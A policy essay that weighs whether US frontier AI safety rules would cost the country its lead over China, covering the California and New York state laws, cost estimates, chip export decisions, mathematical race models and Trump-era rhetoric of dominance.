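Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. So far, other states' actions support that description. New York followed California's model, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

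A few states can affect the whole country because there are few frontier developers, and they mostly sell the same models everywhere. Many are based in California. A company could move its headquarters to Texas, but New York's law would still apply to any frontier model it deployed in New York, and no large developer is likely to give up that market. Once a company publishes a framework for one state, people in every other state can also read it.

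For the largest developers, the California and New York laws together are arguably a better set of transparency rules than Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. They require public documents, enforceable promises and incident reports, none of which the order required. But unlike the order, they don't require advance notice of training runs, and they accept summaries of test results.

The lead-time argument depends on federal rules that would make companies slow down when a model looks dangerous, and the state laws are a much poorer substitute for those. California and New York can fine a company for hiding a bad result or breaking a promise to wait, but they can't make it wait if it never promised to.

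The states may also struggle to understand what companies send them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the agency is gaining some expertise. Reason Foundation warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them properly. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its office, which should make it easier to hire specialists. However, neither act gives its agency the power to test a model or inspect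 a laboratory.

Even a well-staffed state office would lack classified information, such as the NSA's hacking benchmarks. Both state laws allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither law can require federal agencies to share information in return.

The laws offer almost no protection against abuse of power. They define catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and huge losses, so the definition doesn't cover surveillance or political repression. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal agency could use a contract to exempt a developer from part of the law. A state can regulate the company that builds a model, but it has little control over how the NSA or the immigration authorities use the model.

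Congress could still override these laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal preemption. But both acts allow the state to let developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of its own, if the federal standards are at least as strict. Those standards can be in a guidance document and don't have to be binding federal law. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standards would be breaking state law. If the Super Intelligence Force wrote strict enough reporting standards for its planned early-warning system, California and New York could make them enforceable for companies that opted in, even if they remained voluntary under federal law.

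## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

Someone who fears AI accidents can still favour deregulation. If the world is safer when the United States leads, and safety rules shrink the lead, then repealing a rule can make the world safer even if the rule did some good.

Officials usually put this more bluntly. Sheehan recounts that when Trump called off the signing of his testing order in May 2026, he told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, the blogger Zvi (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warning that the country would lose the race unless Trump's promise to scrap ten regulations for each new one was applied to AI.

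Whether the defence works depends on how much a rule would shrink the American lead. The invented figures used earlier were a 10% chance of disaster under an American lead and 15% in a close race. If a rule cuts the first figure to 9% and leaves the second unchanged, it is worth having as long as the chance that it turns the lead into a close race is below one in six.

The defence of deregulation is stronger when the concern is abuse of power. Frontier safety laws barely address abuse by governments, so someone who worries only about Chinese repression would see no benefit to weigh against the delay they cause. Even a small delay would count against the rules, though it would also do little harm.

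### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety rules, tried to work out the cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He had in mind laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. He equates this with a lead of one to two years.
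2. The non-profit testers METR and Apollo Research spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might need $25 million to do similar work, while he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add about a thousandth to the cost.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested about 1% of training costs in all.
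4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. A country that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could therefore still train one about 9.8 times as big.

Chip exports matter far more by his figures, which come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that ratio to ten, and open sales of advanced chips would reduce it to about two.

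Alexander thinks Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination would have done more damage than safety rules, because it would have required paperwork from schools, hospitals and small businesses that merely use AI. China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, so rules of that kind would slow the United States where China is strongest.

He also argues that safety rules could lengthen the lead, since a company that secures its model weights against a rogue AI also secures them against Chinese spies. That's plausible, but SB 53 sets no security standard, so the gain is probably modest.

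### Redoing the arithmetic

Alexander's ratios are easier to judge when converted to time. If a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, and equal ratios convert to equal amounts of time, a 2% rise in training costs sets the United States back three to six days.

His estimate of a one-to-two-year US lead now looks generous, however, because testers put Chinese models four to eight months behind in 2026. His estimate of training costs may also be too high. If a training run cost $1 billion, $25 million of testing would add 2.5%. Multiplying that by ten to account for staffing and delay, as his contacts did, would give 25%.

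| Change | Compute ratio falls from 10 to | Time lost if tenfold is worth 12–24 months | Time lost if tenfold is worth 4–8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 | 3–6 days | 1–2 days |
| Rules add 25% to training costs | 8 | 5–10 weeks | 12–24 days |
| Open chip sales | 2 | 8–17 months | 3–6 months |

The last row overstates the immediate effect of chip sales, because the twofold ratio describes only the computing power added in a year. Each country's total computing power would change more slowly. Even so, chip policy matters several times more than the expensive version of the rules.

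The tenfold figure dates from 2025. A newer comparison, from the analysis Anthropic cites, covers only chip production and puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to one in Nvidia's favour. A 2% loss would reduce that to 24.5 to one. The real ratio is less lopsided because Chinese companies also smuggle and rent American chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China.

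### Krishnan's objection

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, the essayist Rohit Krishnan accepted most of Alexander's premises but rejected his conclusion. He thinks the direct cost of a rule is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view it strains the business far more than that share suggests. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and the young researchers whom AI companies want to hire may dislike compliance work.

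Krishnan also doubts that China will be content to follow the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party can move a lot of money quickly once it decides something matters.

His point about delay is a good one, because the lead is a length of time and money isn't the only way to lose it. A rule that held up every frontier model by a month would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of four to eight months. That is much worse than anything in the 2% row of the table. (It also makes the lead-time argument awkward, since a lead too short to pay for a month of testing can't buy much safety.)

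But Krishnan doesn't measure the delay either. He gives no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he grants that they presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. Several of the laws he lists concern discrimination, deepfakes or chatbots that pass as human, which have little to do with frontier safety. SB 53 doesn't make companies wait to release a model, but the Senate draft might, because it would let the government block a release. Even then, a company could keep using the blocked model to build the next one, so delaying a release by a month wouldn't necessarily delay research by a month, though it would cost the company revenue.

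SB 53 has applied since January, and this year's gaps are not far from the seven-month average of earlier years. This suggests that compliance work hasn't greatly reduced the lead, but the evidence is weak because distillation and chip supplies changed over the same period. On talent, a commenter on Krishnan's essay who knew many strong AI researchers replied that most wanted some care taken and that many had ended up at Anthropic.

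Krishnan ends with a decision tree in which safety rules are a disaster if AI begins to improve itself, the race with China is close, and the rules slow the United States appreciably, because every month of delay would matter. But a misaligned system that could improve itself would also be the hardest to catch in time, so the rules would also be more valuable in that case.

He concedes that most current proposals don't yet seem to have the effect he fears. His objection therefore justifies scrutinizing any rule that imposes a delay, but it doesn't do much to justify repealing reporting and disclosure rules.

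### China caught up under heavier rules

Sheehan points out that over the past four years China had the most burdensome AI rules in the world and still largely caught up with the United States. This suggests that regulation is not fatal to competitiveness.

China's rules slowed its companies at first. After a 2023 regulation required developers to register public chatbots and test them before release, some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were far behind American ones at the time, and the gap looked likely to widen, but by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was alarming investors in Silicon Valley.

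Sheehan adds that regulation did not cause this. He gives more weight to capital, researchers and computing power. He also thinks the Chinese government limited the damage by issuing narrow rules, revising them often and meeting companies regularly, until its officials understood the technology well enough to enforce the rules sensibly.

China's record shows that a country can regulate AI without falling behind, but China might have caught up sooner without its rules. A follower can also absorb delays more easily than a leader, because it can copy methods that others have already proved. And the Chinese government seems to have thought that rules had drawbacks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, notes that it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 draft.

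### Does removing rules buy security?

Chinese developers got enough advanced chips to stay within months of their American rivals, which weakens a 2023 argument for regulation. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks had argued that the United States was far enough ahead to adopt guardrails without losing its lead, partly because export controls "all but guarantee" that China couldn't get the chips for the next generation of models.

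Abiri starts from the opposite premise, that leads are short. He calls the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that this belief requires three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause serious delay, and that getting there first brings more security than the haste destroys.

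As evidence on whether leads last, he cites a public ranking of chatbots based on users' comparisons. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American companies had about ten times the computing power and attracted nearly 12 times the private investment. Methods spread through published research, open-weight models and people changing jobs. This is a good argument against giving up safety for a permanent lead, but it also weakens the claim that an American lead makes the world safer, because any protection from a short lead would be brief. Anthropic would reply that leads disappear because Washington leaves loopholes open, and chatbot rankings do miss some of the gap that appears in private tests.

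Abiri's evidence on delay is weaker. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision were authorised 40% faster than usual, and the median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a good regulator with a slow one, but an AI company choosing between Biden's order and its repeal would care how regulation compares with no regulation. Abiri acknowledges that rules can go wrong, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

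He is most persuasive on security itself. If American developers rush out models that help with cyberattacks or pathogens, adversaries can use them too. Like Tegmark, he also expects racing to end in systems that nobody controls, as each country's haste pushes the other to cut corners. This shows that speed does harm, but not that the harm always outweighs the benefits. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be catastrophic could accept all of this and still want to go faster.

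### What chip policy reveals

An administration that thought every month of the lead was precious would guard its chips first. The Trump administration has moved back and forth.

In May 2025, two days before Biden's worldwide controls on AI chips were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). That April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within the export limits, but it allowed the sales again three months later (Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

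The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, formally changed its policy in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau used to presume it would refuse a licence for such chips, but now judges applications case by case. A seller has to show that exports will not delay American orders, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that its shipments of a product to China will not exceed half its shipments to American customers. The bureau said the change was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

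Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It stopped even though it had US approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

The H200 sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). But Chinese supply is so small that 2% matters. If a dollar of H200s bought as much computing power as an average dollar of Nvidia's sales, they would have raised China's share from Huawei's 4% to about 6%, and cut the ratio of new American to Chinese supply from 25 to one to about 16 to one. A 2% safety cost would have cut it to 24.5 to one. The calculation is crude because it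 counts all of Nvidia's other customers as American and covers only one quarter, but the difference is too large for those flaws to explain.

Washington has been tightening its controls on AI chips since November. A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but they did not resolve their dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

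The administration defends the sales. Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and some supporters argue that China will build fewer of its own chips if it can buy American ones. Alexander answers that Beijing wants self-sufficiency and would buy the chips while developing its own. Krishnan disagrees with Alexander about safety rules but also thinks chip restrictions are probably good, and notes that Liang has called access to chips his biggest obstacle.

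The defence also changes what "lead" means. Selling more American chips may increase Nvidia's market share, but the safety argument depends on American models being months ahead, and market share doesn't give anyone time to test them. Officials who were willing to give up some of those months for revenue and better relations with Beijing can't consistently call a delay of a few days unacceptable when its purpose is safety. The November rule suggests that they do value the lead, but as one interest among several.

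## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

According to the lead-time argument, a comfortable lead makes a company less tempted to skip tests and a government less afraid to write rules.

Time also matters because researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by studying and using existing models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace each model twice as quickly, researchers get half as long with it. Researchers then know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability.

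### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has three numbers:

- Capability (*c*) is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety (*s*) runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for all of them. It is also the probability that the team's AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
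- Enmity (*e*) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to overtake.

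1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival.
2. To win instead, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also what it can expect to get.
3. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
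4. The leader gains nothing by being less safe than it has to be, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and apply it to any number of teams by measuring Δ between the first and the second.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, the same lead allows a safety of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, its rival could overtake it with a safety of just under 0.4. The rival's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.36 if it lost.

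So in this model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, up to the point where it takes every precaution. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. If a country doubled its lead but also doubled enmity, for example through hostile language, it would be no safer.

In the model, a lead is the share of all possible precautions that a rival would have to drop to catch up, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of them. Converting a lead in months to this scale depends on how long the precautions take. If taking every precaution delayed a developer by a year, a lead of four to eight months would be about 0.33 to 0.67. If the delay were a month, the leader could take every precaution and still win. Even in Alexander's higher estimate, safety rules would use up only 12 to 24 days of a four-to-eight-month lead, so the present lead should already leave enough time for testing and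 reporting. It may not leave enough for harder work, such as learning to control systems more capable than their makers, which could take years.

### A lead that nobody can see

The formula applies only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. When each team knows its own capability but not the other's, the leader's safety in a two-team race is *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. This expression doesn't include the rival's capability, so the leader takes the same precautions whether its rival is just behind or far behind. Companies whose rivals keep their best models private are partly in this position.

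More knowledge can also be dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
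| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Ding cites this paper in ChinAI to support his doubts about a large American lead. The passage he quotes is about teams that know only their own capability. In that case, adding teams raises the danger when skipping precautions gives a big advantage, but lowers it when skill matters much more, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. This finding is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. The formula for a leader that can't see its lead would have supported Ding's doubts better.

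### Later models

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. In its "pacing" equilibrium, the firm behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

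That roughly matches the lead-time argument, but it happens only if the risk of disaster is high enough. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Evenly matched firms can also pause together, so a close race isn't always reckless. But the firms care only about their own lost profits, so they would take more risk than the public might want.

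Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the finding that knowledge is dangerous. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Similarly, when the risk is high, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they can't see each other clearly, each waits for the other to stop first.

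A longer lead could also make the follower less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This wouldn't matter in the 2013 model, where only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a company in second place can cause one too, so a more desperate Chinese follower might offset some of the safety gained from a careful American leader.

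All of these models assume that the developers recognise the danger. In the 2013 model, the leader knows the exact odds of a disaster, and no outcome is worse for it. A leader that thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to take precautions, however far ahead it was. The lead-time argument therefore depends partly on whether American officials and executives believe the danger is real.

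### The canceled signing

Trump called off the signing of his testing order in May 2026. According to Sheehan, he told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead. The weaker order he signed on June 2 cut the maximum testing period from 90 days to 30.

If the lead-time argument described this administration, being ahead would have been a reason to sign. Trump gave it as a reason not to.

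In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead cited the fear of falling behind. "We can't pause," he said, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Taken literally, that is an enmity of about 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If the administration treats both being ahead and the fear of falling behind as reasons against rules, it is hard to think of a lead that would make it slow down.

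Still, Trump signed the testing order in June and the accord with the AI companies in September. Both followed alarming news about hacking by AI models, not a jump in the American lead. Evidence of danger seems to have moved the administration towards caution, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well.

### Is a lead of a few months a fair test?

A defender of the lead-time argument can reply that the United States has never had the kind of lead the argument is about. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic had a year or two in mind, but in May Anthropic described the actual lead as "at least several months". Holding each new model for 90 days would have used up three-quarters of a four-month lead, or three-eighths of an eight-month one. Cutting the period to 30 days is roughly what one would expect of a cautious leader that wasn't very far ahead.

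The objection that the lead is too short is a reasonable reply to the 90-day figure, but it doesn't support Trump's explanation. He didn't complain about the length of the lead, and the programme was voluntary, so no company would have had to wait. If a lead of less than a year never counts, nobody can test the argument until the country has already taken the risk of relying on it.

A crude comparison of 2023 and 2025 fits the argument that a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Chinese models were further behind American ones in 2023, when Biden ordered companies to report on their training runs, than in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. But the change of president explains the revocation at least as well as the smaller lead does.

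Amodei now treats the lead as time available for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress after the attack on Hugging Face and wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, the same essay argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A lead of four to eight months is shorter than a year or two, so Amodei's plan needs either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and that cooperation is the plan's last and hardest step.

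Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for measuring the American lead in computing power rather than months. The United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when the two are at the same level. The United States could then give up its lead to work on safety and still pull ahead again. Rushing can also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If this is right, the country doesn't need a larger lead to be careful. However, the argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and 1.9 is a rough estimate.

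Bauschard warns that if the United States aimed for a very long lead, China might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. An American government that expected this would have a reason to hurry even though it was far ahead.

### The race between American companies

The 2013 formula measures the leader's lead over the second-placed team, whatever that team's nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's nearest competitors. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over what he saw as a race between the two to build systems that may be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Axios reported. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that competition for customers and investment among a few largely unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and observes that Anthropic is currently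 winning.

American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to China, and this lower enmity helps, but it may not help enough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that enmity could differ between teams but don't work out the result. If we extend their formula, the rival with the lowest Δ/*e* limits how safe the leader can be, because the leader has to stop every rival from overtaking. Suppose a Chinese company is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1, and an American one is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.25. The Chinese company limits the leader to a safety of 0.4 and the American one limits it to 0.2, so doubling the lead over the Chinese company would leave the limit at 0.2.

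This is a serious problem for the lead-time argument, because it means a country's lead doesn't automatically make its companies careful. A lead over China gives the United States room to slow all its companies down together, but someone has to organise that. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a July statement asking the government to help build the tools for slowing down. Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

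*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this domestic race from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human experts in every field. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies racing at full speed take 18 months to get there and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The resulting figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

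| Who is racing, and under what rule | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies, no common rule | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no common rule | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies, no common rule | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

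Most of the hurry comes from competition for the commercial prize. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also expects the September accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. When companies in the model have to put five times as much computing power into safety, they do capability research faster, and the risk falls only to 54%.

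The race would also end if every company published its discoveries immediately, because none could gain a lead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the discoveries would reach China too, and Gan's model leaves this out.

Anthropic is betting instead that a careful company near the front can pull the others towards better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is speeding up the race to do this, and that it could set the same example from second place. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In November Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

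Under Gan's 12-month rule, using up a year's lead would cut the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A year is the low end of the lead Anthropic hopes for. The US government would have to apply the rule to every American company, but it has no such rule.

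## What does it change when the aim is dominance?

Using a lead for safety means giving up part of it. Someone who values the lead because it leaves room for caution can accept that, but someone who wants to stay ahead for good will see every month spent on testing as a loss. Since January 2025 the federal government has said it wants dominance, though its dealings with China don't always fit that aim.

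### The wording, old and new

Trump's Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, 2025, made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On February 11 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned, in a passage Abiri quotes, that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The White House called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the Race", and the plan's first sentence describes a race for "global dominance".

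The latest example is harder to interpret. On November 19, 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that need careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News, both report that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", he was mainly objecting to international rules, and the remark is weaker evidence about domestic ones than most headlines suggested. But he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which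 is broad whichever word he used.

Some of this language was already in use under Biden. His 2023 order said that responsible innovation would let the United States "lead in AI", and his national security memorandum of October 2024 called on the country to lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Axios reporters concluded in January 2025 that every move Biden's officials made "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

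The newer part is the use of rivalry as a reason to remove rules. Biden restricted China's access to chips and also made American companies report on their models, so he evidently thought a country could race and regulate at once. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". (China's own rules were already heavier.)

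Officials also changed what they meant by winning. Several Biden officials feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a permanent advantage. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", and Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The leader in a race to build a particular technology could slow down before the finish, but a race for customers doesn't end, so there is no obvious moment to relax. But a government that mostly wants customers has less reason to rush towards the most dangerous systems, and unsafe products are harder to export.

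### How the race story spread

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

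Other companies used the story to argue against regulation. In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its users' privacy, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's action plan, and used it to argue for looser copyright limits on training data and more data centres. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman then started a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

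This history shows that companies spread the story and profited from it, but not that they made it up, since China's plan was real. The companies didn't all want the same thing. Anthropic used the race to argue for chip controls, which Nvidia called "misguided". Researchers worried about catastrophic risks, at institutes that the foundation Open Philanthropy supported, also helped shape Biden's policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

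The companies say that the danger from authoritarian AI is real and that competition limits what they can do about safety. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Altman slowed OpenAI's development the same month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". They kept worrying about China after they had stopped asking to go faster, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But the worry also gives a company a respectable reason not to slow down further.

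### Rivalry as a reason to refuse rules

The argument that the US must win the AI race has had mixed success in domestic policy. Supporters of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the moratorium. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and he signed SB 53 a year later.

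The argument works much better on the president. Trump called off the signing in May. At his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that month, he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Because a president can veto a bill, the argument can be effective without persuading Congress.

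### Could the language make China hurry?

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that pursuing dominance could make China less careful. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants AI in order to undermine the Communist Party's rule, they have little reason to spend time on precautions. They might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies into a national champion, or move sooner against Taiwan. China could also build a five- or ten-gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. If Washington instead made clear that it had no such intentions, Chinese leaders would have more room to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity between competitors likewise makes them less cautious.

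There is little direct evidence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the action plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is believable because American advocates of safety rules face the same difficulty whenever a Chinese company does well.

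China's policy doesn't yet look like panic. Its main AI strategy focuses on spreading the technology through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it, and the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Brundage and Werner also thought in April 2025 that Beijing did not yet see AI as a threat to the party's survival.

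The effect of the word "dominance" would be hard to separate from the effect of chip controls. Biden's officials used gentler language while trying to keep China behind, and Amodei's "entente" of democracies would seek military superiority. A Chinese general would probably find either alarming. So milder wording would help a little, but supporters of a long American lead would still have to answer Brundage and Werner.

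### What the talks with Beijing have produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to start new talks on AI safety | A schedule, a working group or a signed text |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | A definition of an incident |
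| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions | Any explanation of how it would work |

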